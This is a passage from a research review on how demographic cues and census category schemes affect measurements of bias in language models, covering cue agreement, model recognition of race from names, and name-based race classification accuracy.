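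| Cues compared | Correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Different datasets of conversations | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | about 0.49 |

The results for gender were similar. Correlating shifts is a better test than correlating answers, but it can't detect every disagreement. Adding the same amount to every shift leaves the correlation unchanged, so the test would miss a uniform bonus or penalty for one group, which an auditor would want to find.

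The team found that shifts in model output correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, but at only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. The cues therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement that two measures of the same thing agree more closely than measures of different things. Labels separated the groups most, with a correlation of 0.89 between Black and White users, compared with 0.99 for names and conversations.

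This result counts against the cues, but not necessarily against the models. The right answers to these questions don't depend on race, so a perfectly fair model would respond identically to Black and White users, and the cues would fail the test in the same way. The test would be more informative about the cues on a task where the groups do differ, such as a survey of political opinions.

### The shared baseline

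Every shift is measured from the same uncued answer, so random variation in that answer affects the shifts for all the cues at once. Suppose a model is equally likely to say yes or no to each health question, and no cue has any effect. In a single run, the uncued answer counts as 1 (yes) or 0 (no), while the average answer over 100 Black names will be close to 0.5. Every list of names will then show a shift of about −0.5 on questions where the uncued answer was yes, and about +0.5 where it was no. The lists' shifts would correlate almost perfectly across questions even though the names had no effect.

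In the same invented case, the correlation between dialect and names would be lower, at about 0.71. Each list supplies 100 Black names per question, but each question has only one AAVE version, whose answer is as noisy as the uncued one. Some of the gap between the 0.99 for names and the 0.49 for dialect may therefore come from how many prompts Tonneau and colleagues ran for each cue.

The real distortion is probably smaller, at least for GPT-5.2. The team ran 150 questions per task and cue five times. The standard deviation of a cue's average answer across runs was at most 0.013 for health questions and 0.021 for legal ones, compared with 0.041 if each answer were a coin flip. Noise also can't explain why conversations correlate with other cues at only about 0.7, since conversations have as many versions per question as names do. Other measures of correlation gave similar results, but they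 use the same baseline. Computing each cue's shifts from a separate set of uncued answers would be a more direct check.

Some of the agreement may also be real but unrelated to demographics. The names and labels both appeared in a memory note before the question, and any such note might make a model more cautious or more generous. The experiment did not test a note unrelated to demographics, such as one about the user's favourite colour, which would show how much of the 0.84 comes from the format.

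### How often the gap reverses

Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by that for White users, for each cue in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of eight combinations when they compared women and men.

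Many of these reversals are tiny. For Llama's legal advice, the ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so one cue favoured Black users, but by less than a tenth of a percent. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, they ran from 0.999 to 1.018. Only three of the nine combinations show a reversal of at least 1% in each direction for race, and only two do for gender. The clearest case for race is GPT-5.2's legal advice, where one cue put Black users 4.1% behind and another put them 2.4% ahead.

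The team then measured how often an audit using a single cue would reach a different conclusion from the most common one across all the cues. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They say these audits get the direction of the gap wrong, which is too strong, because they sorted conclusions into three kinds (one group ahead, the other group ahead, or no difference). An audit that found no gap therefore also counted as disagreeing with a majority that found one.

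The majority is also a questionable standard. Three of the cues are lists of names, which nearly always agree with one another and can outvote the single dialect cue. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations for race, and conversations did in five, but that doesn't show that they are less accurate than names. In two combinations, five of the eight available cues disagreed with the "majority", so it must have been only a plurality. The team got the same percentages when they replaced the majority with an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates, but that average also favours names, because each list had about 200 times as many prompts as dialect.

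Changing the cue affected the answers much more than changing the group did. In the repeated runs of GPT-5.2, the share of yes answers to health questions was 72% under one cue condition and 92% under another, and the average salary it advised ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across cue conditions. The largest gap between racial groups in its salary advice was 1.8%, or about $1,600.

### Gaps that appear only with some cues

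In Weeber and colleagues' 24 combinations of task and demographic variable, real conversations produced significant gaps in 9, compared with 1 for names in the system prompt and 20 for labels in the user's message. The sizes vary just as much. In this table, an asterisk marks a significant difference, and the first two rows are in percentage points:

| Difference | Label, user's message | Label, system prompt | Real conversation | Name, user's message | Name, system prompt |
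|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to seek medical care, White minus Black | −8.9* | −5.3* | −1.3* | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Agreement with Reddit's verdict, White minus Black | +4.0* | +1.1* | −1.2* | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Recommended salary, age 18–34 minus 55 and over | −$7,849* | −$5,286* | +$177 | −$58 | −$78 |

The first row shows a gap that shrinks as the cue becomes less explicit. In the second row, labels and conversations have opposite effects, and both are significant. The third row could be a sensible inference or a bias, depending on how much the model should infer from age. The salary questions already state the applicant's experience, so a model that adds several thousand dollars for age is probably counting experience twice.

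The researchers consider real conversations their most realistic cue, since some conversation precedes every message after the first. Conversations produced gaps in nine combinations, but another cue produced significant differences between exactly the same groups in only two of them. In 12 of the 15 combinations where conversations produced no gap, at least one other cue did. An auditor who used labels to predict which groups differ in ordinary use would usually be wrong.

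Still, the results for conversations come from few people. Each persona had only five conversations, and the team did not control their topics. For salary questions, these produced about 10,500 answers per persona (100 questions, seven models and three answers each time), and the significance test treated every answer as a separate observation. With real conversations, the models recommended $666 more to users aged 35–54 than to older users, a statistically significant difference. One unusual conversation out of five could account for this difference if it raised the recommended salary by $3,330, and Neplenbroek and colleagues later showed that individual conversations can change salary advice by much more than that. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 conversations per combination of race and gender, so their results depend less on any one person. They found little average difference between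 Black and White users.

### How often models notice the group

One reason why cues disagree is that models may recognize the group from some cues and not from others. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts again and asked them to guess whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. They told the models to guess even if the evidence was weak. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a cue for a Black user where the model guessed correctly:

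| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names, Rosenman list | 11.2 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Names, Elder–Hayes list | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Names, Tzioumis list | 4.7 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Conversations, PRISM | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Conversations, Community Alignment | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Without a cue, Llama and OLMo-2 predicted that the user was White almost every time, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". So when a name doesn't suggest a Black user to the two smaller models, they default to White.

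The Rosenman list has more distinctive names, such as Tyquan and Quanisha, than the Elder–Hayes list, which includes Marcus, Omar and Maya. GPT-5.2 recognized the Rosenman names about four times as often. Yet across the three models, the lists shifted the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. If race were driving these shifts, one would expect the more recognizable names to have a noticeably different effect. The high correlation probably comes more from the format and the shared baseline than from anything the models inferred about race.

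Asking a model to guess a person's race gives only indirect evidence of what it does when it gives advice. It might associate a name with Black Americans too weakly to change its guess from White, or it might guess correctly when asked and otherwise ignore race. Labels are the only cue that leaves little doubt that the models noticed the group.

### What else the cues change

Tonneau and colleagues measured each prompt's reading difficulty using the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the school grade a text is suited to from the length of its sentences and words. The uncued prompts averaged about grade 6. Adding a conversation raised this by about five grades, a label by 1.6 and a name by about 1.2, while writing the prompt in AAVE lowered it by 0.7. Conversations also increased the average length from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset, and made the text much more positive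 in tone. The dialect versions sometimes replaced a city's name with a nickname, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago.

The team then estimated the separate effects of the race the model guessed, the race the cue was meant to convey, and the reading grade. They compared versions of the same question with one another, so differences between jobs or symptoms could not influence the result. The effects on health and legal advice are in percentage points:

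| Model and task | Model guesses Black, not White | Cue is for a Black user, not a White one | One grade harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama, legal | +4.2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama, salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo-2, health | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| OLMo-2, legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| OLMo-2, salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2, health | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
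| GPT-5.2, legal | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

The reading grade had a significant effect in all nine rows, and the guessed race in seven. In those seven, the guessed race had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal, so the team concluded that the models' behaviour follows their own inferences about the user. The exceptions are GPT-5.2's health and legal advice, where the intended race had a small but significant effect and the guessed race had no significant effect. The conclusion is therefore weakest for GPT-5.2, the most capable of the three models.

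Labels in the prompts may also explain some of these effects attributed to inferred race. OLMo-2 guessed "Black" almost only when the prompt contained a label, and the analysis doesn't include the kind of cue as a separate factor. When the team added controls for length, vocabulary, grammar, sentiment and politeness, the model's guess had a significant effect in only four of the nine rows, none of them for GPT-5.2.

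The effects of reading grade also need to be interpreted with caution, because the grade is probably a proxy for other features of the conversation, including its length, tone and topic. At the rate in the table, a conversation that raises the grade by five would make OLMo-2 about 18 percentage points more likely to answer yes to a legal question. Longer sentences alone are unlikely to have such a large effect.

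OLMo-2's response to dialect is the strongest evidence that a cue can work without any inference about race. The model never guessed that a user who wrote in AAVE was Black, yet rewriting the questions in AAVE lowered its recommended salaries by 8% and raised the share of yes answers in the other two tasks by 4% and 8%. These were the largest dialect effects in any of the three models, and preventing OLMo-2 from guessing users' race would not remove them. Because the comparison was with uncued standard English rather than a dialect typical of White speakers, the results measure the effect of writing in AAVE, not a gap between Black and White users.

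Dialect did not work only in this way. Among the AAVE prompts, Llama recommended salaries about $11,000 lower when it guessed that the user was Black, while GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $6,000 higher when it made the same guess. This analysis no longer compared versions of the same question, so the differences may only reflect which jobs led each model to guess "Black".

### Whether names work because models miss them

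The low recognition rates support the earlier suggestion that names produce fewer clichés than labels partly because they are a weaker signal. Tonneau and colleagues tested two of the models that Lutz and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Llama recognized at most 11.2% of the prompts with Black names and OLMo-2 recognized none, so a weak signal plausibly explains much of the improvement in those models. The comparison is imperfect because Lutz and colleagues used surnames with a title and had the model speak as the person instead of giving that person advice.

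If a name acts like a weaker version of an explicit label, its effect should depend on how often the model recognizes the group it signals. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,239 more when it classified a user as Black. Multiplying this by its recognition rates gives an expected gap of about $440 for the Rosenman list and $110 for the Elder–Hayes list. On a salary of nearly $90,000, both are half a percent or less. Names produced little or no average gap, which is consistent with this explanation but also with names having no racial effect.

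A weak signal is unlikely to be the full explanation, because structured labels also reduced clichés. That explanation also fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that names usually moved Black personas' answers closer to those of Black participants.

A more decisive experiment would sort names by whether the model recognizes them, then count the clichés in each set. If recognized names produced as many clichés as labels do, the advantage of names would come from the model not recognizing them, and it would shrink as models got better at doing so. The advantage may already be shrinking with GPT-5.2, which recognized names from the Rosenman list three times as often as Llama did.

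### System prompts and user messages

Both the kind of cue and its position mattered in Weeber and colleagues' experiment, and cues had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt. With labels, their pairwise tests show gaps in 10 of the 24 combinations when the cue is in the system prompt and 19 when it is in the user's message (one fewer than the team's overall test). With names, the tests show gaps in 1 combination for the system prompt and 4 for the user's message.

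Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, reached the opposite conclusion. They told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness, and asked for a 200-word description of each group. A classifier then rated how negative each description was. For each described group, they subtracted the lowest rating from the highest across the 50 kinds of user, and averaged the results. A score of 0 would mean that the model describes a group just as negatively to everyone. This table gives the score with the user's group in the system prompt minus the score with it in the user's message:

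| Size of model | GPT-4o family | Claude 3.5 family | Gemini 1.5 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.062 |
| Larger | 0.127 | 0.335 | 0.197 |

The two conditions differed in more than position. The user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist". The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which amounts to a request to adapt the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet adapted them thoroughly. When the identity was in the system prompt, the model told socialists that centrists help to maintain economic inequality and told nationalists that centrists lack courage. With the same identities in the user's message, it gave both groups similar neutral descriptions.

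The instruction may also have led models to confuse a user persona with a speaker persona. Some models answered as though they belonged to the user's group, with openings such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". In a second task, models ranked cases by priority, for example for an organ transplant. When the system prompt said the user was Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro explained its ranking in an imitation of AAVE. In five of the six models, the rankings differed more from those given without a cue when the cue was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

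Weeber and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Neumann and colleagues, but the results conflict less than that suggests. Weeber and colleagues' system prompts mostly just stated the user's group, as in "The user is Hispanic", without asking the model to stay true to it. GPT-4o-mini is the only model in both studies, and in Neumann and colleagues' main comparison it was the one model for which position made practically no difference. The tasks and measures also differed. Neumann and colleagues used the difference between the highest and lowest of 50 ratings, which depends on two extreme cases, while Weeber and colleagues compared group averages. An experiment that used identical wording in both positions, with and without the instruction to stay true to the group, could resolve the disagreement. For now, a claim that one position produces more bias holds only for the prompts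 and models tested.

### Limits and newer models

In both large comparisons, the models mostly had to answer with a yes, a no or a number. This makes differences easy to measure but hides changes in tone or explanation that a user might notice. Only one of Weeber and colleagues' tasks was open-ended, and it showed few gaps. Tonneau and colleagues covered only two racial groups and two genders in the United States, and all the users in their gender comparison were Black or White. They accessed GPT-5.2 through the developer interface and turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save money, so the results may not match what people see in the chatbot.

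Kimi K2.6, a newer and larger model, also had trouble recognizing race from conversations. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' test, it scored 68.4 out of 100 for ethnicity, less than the 73.2 it would have got by always naming the largest group. But that test used only conversations as cues, and it is still unclear whether newer models respond as differently to names, labels and dialect.

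## Census categories, self-identification and the choice of category scheme

Tonneau and colleagues and Weeber and colleagues both compared cues but took the definitions of the groups as given. Different cues often rely on different definitions of a group, so they can produce different results simply because they refer to different people. For example, most of the Black users in Kearney and colleagues' experiment came from Africa, whereas lists of distinctively Black names come from American records.

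A category scheme is a set of groups and the rule that sorts people into them. For decades, the main official list in the United States had no Middle Eastern category. A woman in Michigan whose parents came from Lebanon might choose White from that list, because the official definition of White includes Middle Eastern origins, or "Some Other Race". In her own words, she might be Lebanese American, Arab or Maronite. Strangers might take her for White or Hispanic. The list, her choice from it, her own description and other people's judgment are four different things, and if a study only calls its personas "White", readers can't tell which of these the label refers to.

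The right category scheme depends on the research question. Discrimination depends largely on how others classify people, since a landlord, for example, acts on what he sees or hears. A simulated survey has to use the categories of the poll it is compared with, because the human answers are grouped by them. To detect whether a model misportrays a group, researchers need to know how its members describe themselves.

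### The American standard

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the racial and ethnic categories for federal agencies. Under its 1997 standard, forms asked whether a person was Hispanic or Latino and, in a separate question, asked for their race. People could choose more than one race. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Census Bureau organized the answers in 2020. The six major race groups were White, Black, Asian, Native American (including Alaska Natives), Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians) and "Some Other Race". These were divided into regional groups, such as European, Caribbean, and Middle Eastern or North African, and then into detailed groups, such as Basque, Nigerian, Thai and Navajo Nation. The Middle Eastern group was therefore one level below the categories that model studies usually borrow.

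The Bureau allowed up to eight race codes per person, and it counted people in two ways. A person is in a group "alone" if all their codes fall within it, and in a group "alone or in any combination" if at least one does. Someone who reports being British and Thai is European in combination but not European alone. A person can also be mixed at one level of the scheme but not at the next. Someone who reports being British, Scottish and Dutch is European alone, but isn't British, Scottish or Dutch alone.

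The choice between these rules can change a group's measured opinions even when everyone's answers stay the same. Suppose 80 people in a town report only Navajo and 60% of them support a policy, while 120 report Navajo together with another race and 40% of them support it. Support is 60% if the group includes only people who are Navajo alone, but 48% if it includes everyone who is Navajo alone or in combination. A researcher who compares a "Navajo" persona with the wrong figure could report a 12-point error that came entirely from the counting rule.

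In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget revised the standard, merging the two questions into one that accepts several answers and adding a top-level Middle Eastern or North African category. The woman in Michigan would now have a category that fits her, and a Black Dominican could select both Black and Hispanic in one question. But data collected under the old standard keep the old categories, so researchers can easily end up comparing a model's answers to a prompt that uses the new categories with answers from people who were never offered them.

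### Official categories in prompts and datasets

At least one persona prompt uses the old definition of White word for word. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to solve maths problems as strong or weak middle school students, and in some conditions they also specified the student's race. They took their definitions from the US Department of Education. The prompt defines a White American as someone with origins in "any of the original peoples of Europe, the Middle East, or North Africa", so the student could be Norwegian or Egyptian by descent. It defines an African American as someone with origins in any of Africa's black racial groups, which covers both a recent immigrant from Nigeria and someone whose family has lived in Georgia for 200 years.

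Senthil Kumar and colleagues used official definitions to reduce the risk of introducing bias. They didn't compare prompts with and without the definitions, so it's unclear whether the definitions affected the models' outputs. A model given the label "White American" might well portray the same student with or without a definition.

An official definition doesn't keep stereotypes out. Some of the prompts included a sample answer, which the team chose from a model's output and edited lightly where necessary. In the sample for a strong Hispanic student, the student opens with "¡Hola!" and says in Spanish that the problem was easy. This is only one example, but it became part of the instructions for later runs. If Spanish appeared in those runs, nobody could tell whether it came from the label, the definition or the sample.

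#### Groups that the data lack

A category scheme also has to match the human data. OpinionQA has no Middle Eastern or nonbinary respondents, so Lutz and colleagues could use only 8 of their 15 groups in the survey task. They could examine how models portray nonbinary Middle Eastern people, but couldn't check the accuracy of the opinions models attribute to them.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Pew polls behind OpinionQA to train models to answer as members of 13 groups. They sorted respondents by party (two groups), gender (two), education (three), income (three) and marital status (three). The scheme has no separate group for independents or nonbinary people, and it doesn't include race.

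The scheme also determined which questions the models were trained on. Zhao and colleagues kept a question for a given trait only if at least two groups had different most common answers. Of 1,065 training questions, 939 passed this test for party, 758 for education, 648 for income, 645 for marital status and 450 for gender. The test ignores differences that don't change the most common answer. If 95% of men and 55% of women said yes to a question, the gender training data would exclude it despite the 40-point gap.

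Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, had the opposite problem, because their scheme had more groups than their data. They collected 500,000 stories from five models, using prompts that named no race, and inferred the characters' race from their first names. Their scheme had seven categories, following the revision the government was then proposing. Their main source of names was Florida's voter register, which covers 27.4 million people but has only five of the seven categories. Its White category includes most Middle Eastern people, and it combines Pacific Islanders with Asians.

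Shieh and colleagues used a second set of names for the two added categories, Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander, while acknowledging that a country of origin is not a racial identity. The estimates for these categories therefore depend more on which names researchers consider Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander than the estimates for the other five, such as Black and Hispanic, which are based on the categories people with each name chose on a form.

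They at least split each name across categories instead of forcing it into one. If 60% of the people with a certain name are White, 30% Black and 10% Hispanic, a character with that name counts as 0.6 of a White person, 0.3 of a Black person and 0.1 of a Hispanic person. This preserves the uncertainty about which listed category applies, but it can't recover categories missing from the register.

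### What a broad category hides

Suppose a category contains two subgroups. The larger makes up 60% of the category, and 70% of its members support a policy. The smaller makes up the other 40%, and 30% of its members support it. Support in the whole category is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

If 54% of a persona's answers are yes, that rate matches the category exactly but is 16 points too low for the larger subgroup and 24 points too high for the smaller one. Researchers can't detect these errors from survey data that record only the category.

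The 54% also depends on the mix of subgroups. It would be 50% in a poll that reached equal numbers from both, and 38% in a state where the otherwise smaller subgroup made up 80% of the category. The correct answer for the same label can therefore differ between polls even when opinion within each subgroup is the same.

Reducing a group to its most common answer hides even more. Under the rule Zhao and colleagues used, the model would learn "yes" as this category's position, although 70% of the smaller subgroup disagree. Zhao and colleagues chose the rule because a chatbot usually takes one stance in a conversation, and they do not claim to reproduce disagreement within a group.

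Pooling also complicates the evidence on flattening, because some of the variety within a broad category consists of differences between its subgroups. A persona that always answered like a member of the larger subgroup would look too uniform, even if it portrayed that subgroup perfectly. A more specific label would fix this, but a persona that looked the same because it portrayed nobody accurately would need a better model.

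Splitting categories helps only if each one still has enough people. In a poll of 5,000 people, a group that is 0.7% of the population will have about 35 respondents. If about half of them support a policy, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 17 points, as large as the error that splitting was meant to remove. Even the census offers limited detail on small groups. Haney and colleagues explain that the Census Bureau adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy and releases more detailed tables for larger groups. For groups with fewer than 50 members nationally in 2010, the Bureau released only total counts, for the nation and the states.

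### When other people do the sorting

Hired annotators usually assign the racial categories in face datasets by looking at photographs, so the people pictured don't choose their own. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four such datasets that all used the categories East Asian, South Asian, White and Black. They trained one image classifier on each dataset, so that each learned its annotators' labeling habits, and then showed all four the same faces.

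The classifiers disagreed on some faces, so the meaning of "White" was not quite the same across datasets. Some categories were less consistent than others. Among people whom an annotator had labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree on those who were blond. Some ethnic groups fell outside the category they would seem to belong to. For instance, people from northeast India are South Asian by geography but may have features that many people associate with East Asia.

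Khan and Fu point out that agreement between datasets wouldn't have been entirely reassuring either, since very consistent categories could mean that every dataset encodes the same stereotype. Likewise, if several language models give similar answers for a "Black" persona, they may all have learned something true about Black Americans, or just the same stereotype.

Human coders disagree about race even when they have more than a photograph. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, had a research assistant code the race of 300 authors cited in political science journals, using public information such as university profiles. The assistant couldn't decide for 63 of them. When a second person coded 75 of the authors, the two agreed on 86.7% of the cases they could classify. This sets a rough limit on how closely a model can match a human coder, since a model that correctly predicted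 how everyone identifies could still disagree with the coder.

### Models that sort names into categories

In their main experiment on race, Pipal and colleagues compared models' labels with the self-reported race and ethnicity of 19,998 voters drawn from North Carolina's register. They gave the voters' names to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompt offered White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Middle Eastern, South Asian and Unknown. They then merged South Asian into Asian and treated Middle Eastern answers as missing, which left four categories.

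This table gives the percentage of voters in each group who received one of the four labels, followed by the percentage who received the correct one:

| Self-reported group | Haiku: labelled | Correct | Gemini: labelled | Correct | Qwen: labelled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5 | 30.5 | 89.5 | 81.4 | 96.9 | 78.5 |
| Black | 25.0 | 16.8 | 82.6 | 44.4 | 93.8 | 49.3 |
| Hispanic | 81.8 | 77.2 | 97.8 | 85.1 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
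| Asian | 70.6 | 62.8 | 94.0 | 75.8 | 92.7 | 71.7 |

Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool in the experiment, because it left out most of the hard cases. It refused to classify about a fifth of the voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. When the researchers kept only the most confident half of a conventional name classifier's labels, 94.1% were correct. Three-quarters of the Black voters were missing from Haiku's labelled names, but readers can't tell this if a study reports only the accuracy among those names.

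The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were also older, averaging 55.0 years compared with 50.1 for all Black voters in the sample. One possible reason is that distinctive first names are more common among younger people, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. White voters were actually 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but the gap was about 10 years when calculated from Haiku's labels, and most of that excess comes from the voters it left out.

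Wrong labels tend to shrink the measured differences between groups. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Black voters mislabeled as White raise the Democratic share of the group labeled White. The gap was 33.8 points with Haiku's labels and 18.5 with Qwen's. A statistical method that estimates race and party together came within three points of the true gap, using surnames with or without addresses. The names therefore carried enough information, and the error came from reducing each name to a single label.

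#### People outside the list

The sample included 2,000 voters who had reported something other than the four categories, so any of the four labels would be wrong for them. Of these voters, 60% had chosen "Other", 26% were American Indian and 14% were multiracial. Gemini nevertheless labelled about 80% of them, most often as White, while Haiku left 65% unlabelled. Leaving these voters unlabelled was the better response, but Haiku also tended to leave Black voters unlabelled, even though the scheme included a category for them.

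How researchers code answers afterwards can also change the results. Pipal and colleagues tested counting Middle Eastern answers as White, following the 1997 standard, instead of as missing. This gave labels to at most 1.9% more of the voters, but it reduced Haiku's overstatement of the age gap from 6.0 to 5.4 years and removed Qwen's 0.5-year overstatement. The gap in party registration hardly changed. Because recoding a small group can change one result but not another, researchers need to check its effect on each.

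Most tools that guess gender have no category for nonbinary people. Pipal and colleagues report that, in the survey of scholars by Lockhart and others, every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. Their own prompts also offered only male, female and unknown, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

#### What listing the categories does

For a similar task, Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, described the model as an expert in American names, gave it a person's full name and county, and told it to return only White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other. For 10,000 voters from North Carolina, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83.5% of the time overall and 80.0% for Black voters.

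That is far better than the 44.4% for Black voters in the table above, who also come from North Carolina. The newer model probably accounts for some of the difference. Including the county in the prompt doesn't seem to matter much, because Dasanaike found that Gemini lost only about a point of overall accuracy without it. The prompt's wording may matter more. Pipal and colleagues offered "Unknown" as an answer and used one instruction for all their samples, which told the models that these voters were academic authors. Models might assign a lower probability to a person being Black if the prompt describes that person as an academic author rather than a voter. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both prompts on the same model and names.

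Dasanaike compared six prompts on 2,000 Florida voters. With the default prompt, all five models always answered with one of the listed categories. With a minimal prompt, Gemini 3.0 Flash gave 115 answers outside the list, GLM-5-Turbo gave 262, DeepSeek-V4 gave 1,083, Qwen3.5-Plus gave 1,108 and GPT-4o gave 1,842. These answers counted as wrong, so GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 7.2%.

GPT-4o gave only 158 answers from the list, of which 144, or about 91%, were correct. Its overall accuracy of 7.2% therefore overstates how much worse it had become at recognizing names. However, those 158 may have been the easier names, and the other answers could be synonyms, narrower groups or refusals, which would each mean something different. A strict list with a clear instruction makes the answers comparable, but it conceals how the model would have described people without these constraints.

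A fixed list of categories doesn't guarantee a stable result either. Given the same names and categories, GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with step-by-step reasoning off, but only 33% with high reasoning. With high reasoning, it classified 91% of the voters as White, although only a quarter of them were.

#### Categories outside the United States

In some countries, religion or caste matters more than race. Dasanaike listed religious sects as the categories for Lebanon, and for India used religions in one test and castes in another. Gemini 3.0 Flash identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. It estimated India's religious composition to within an average of 0.3 percentage points, but it sorted village council heads in Rajasthan into four caste categories with only 57.7% accuracy.

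These tests used different samples and measures, but they suggest that a name may be a useful cue to someone's religion but a poor cue to their caste. When groups shared names, the models tended to predict the largest group. A researcher who used such names to create personas from a small group would probably get many personas from the largest group instead.

### The words on the label

Two labels for the same census category can have different effects, and a small test by Pipal and colleagues gives some idea of how large these can be. They tried four instructions on 200 North Carolina voters. The table gives the percentage of names that each model labelled and the percentage of those labels that were correct:

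| Instruction | Haiku: labelled | Correct | Gemini: labelled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity, standard categories | 50 | 80 | 93 | 69 |
| Same task, described as aggregate research | 82 | 61 | 99 | 66 |
| "Ethnic or cultural background", with categories such as "African-descent" | 1 | – | 90 | 67 |
| Standard categories with five examples | 82 | 59 | 95 | 67 |

Asking about "ethnic or cultural background" made Haiku stop answering almost completely but barely affected Gemini. The instruction changed both the question and the category names, so the test can't show which change made Haiku stop answering. It also can't show whether a model treats "African-descent" and "Black" as equivalent.

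The question's wording had an even larger effect on gender. When Pipal and colleagues gave Haiku 200 Chinese names in Latin letters and asked for the person's likely gender, it labelled 8% of them, and 94% of those labels were correct. When they asked which gender each name was more commonly associated with, it labelled every name, but only 55% of the labels were correct, little better than chance. The second question asks about the name rather than the person, and Gautam and colleagues use that distinction to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of names.

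All of this concerns models that classify people, so it doesn't show that a persona would change in the same way if its label changed from "Black" to "African American", or from "Hispanic" to "Latinx". If Wang and colleagues are right about labels, it might, since these words come from different kinds of text. Few Hispanic Americans call themselves Latinx, so by the same reasoning that label should make a persona sound more like an academic or an activist writing about Hispanic people. "African American" and "Black" also cover slightly different groups. A Kenyan student in Ohio, for example, might identify as Black but not as African American. To isolate the effect of the word, researchers would have to change only the label and compare the answers with those of people who use each term for themselves.

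A more specific label such as "Vietnamese American" avoids pooling Vietnamese opinions with those of Indian and Chinese Americans, but it may also lead the model to draw on a narrower set of clichés. Lutz and colleagues found that models tended to mention "heritage" for every group except White people, and naming a country might well make this worse. The label could therefore make the model's opinions more accurate but its self-descriptions more stereotyped. This inference extends the study's results for broad categories to specific ones.

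#### In a person's own words

Letting people describe themselves would avoid imposing a list of categories on them. The closest evidence on whether this improves a simulation comes from Park and colleagues, who found that short paragraphs participants wrote about themselves predicted their survey answers no better than demographics did. This is weak evidence about self-identification because participants weren't asked specifically about their race or gender, but it suggests that a short self-description won't necessarily give a model much information about someone's opinions.

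A direct test would give the model two versions of each of a group of survey respondents, one with the category they chose from a list and one with their own description of the same trait. If the second version predicted their answers better, or if they recognized themselves in it more readily, the list would have left out something useful. The researchers would have to keep other information out of the free descriptions, because someone who writes "a proud Cuban from Miami whose parents fled Castro" reveals a good deal about their politics as well as their ethnicity.

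Even if people's own words produced better personas, researchers who wanted to compare groups would still have to decide which descriptions belong together. An "Afro-Latina from the Bronx" could be counted as Black, Hispanic, both or a group of its own. If a researcher or a model decides, participants are again being classified by others. Participants could decide for themselves, but someone would still have to give them a list of categories.

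## How group boundaries enter a value target

A badly drawn group does more harm in a value target than in a simulated survey. In a survey it produces a wrong estimate, which someone can correct later, but developers build the system to serve the groups in a value target. Merging two groups or splitting one can change what the system should do, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

### Three aims and a human reference

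*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might want from a system that serves people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as a moral philosophy or the outlook of a group. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

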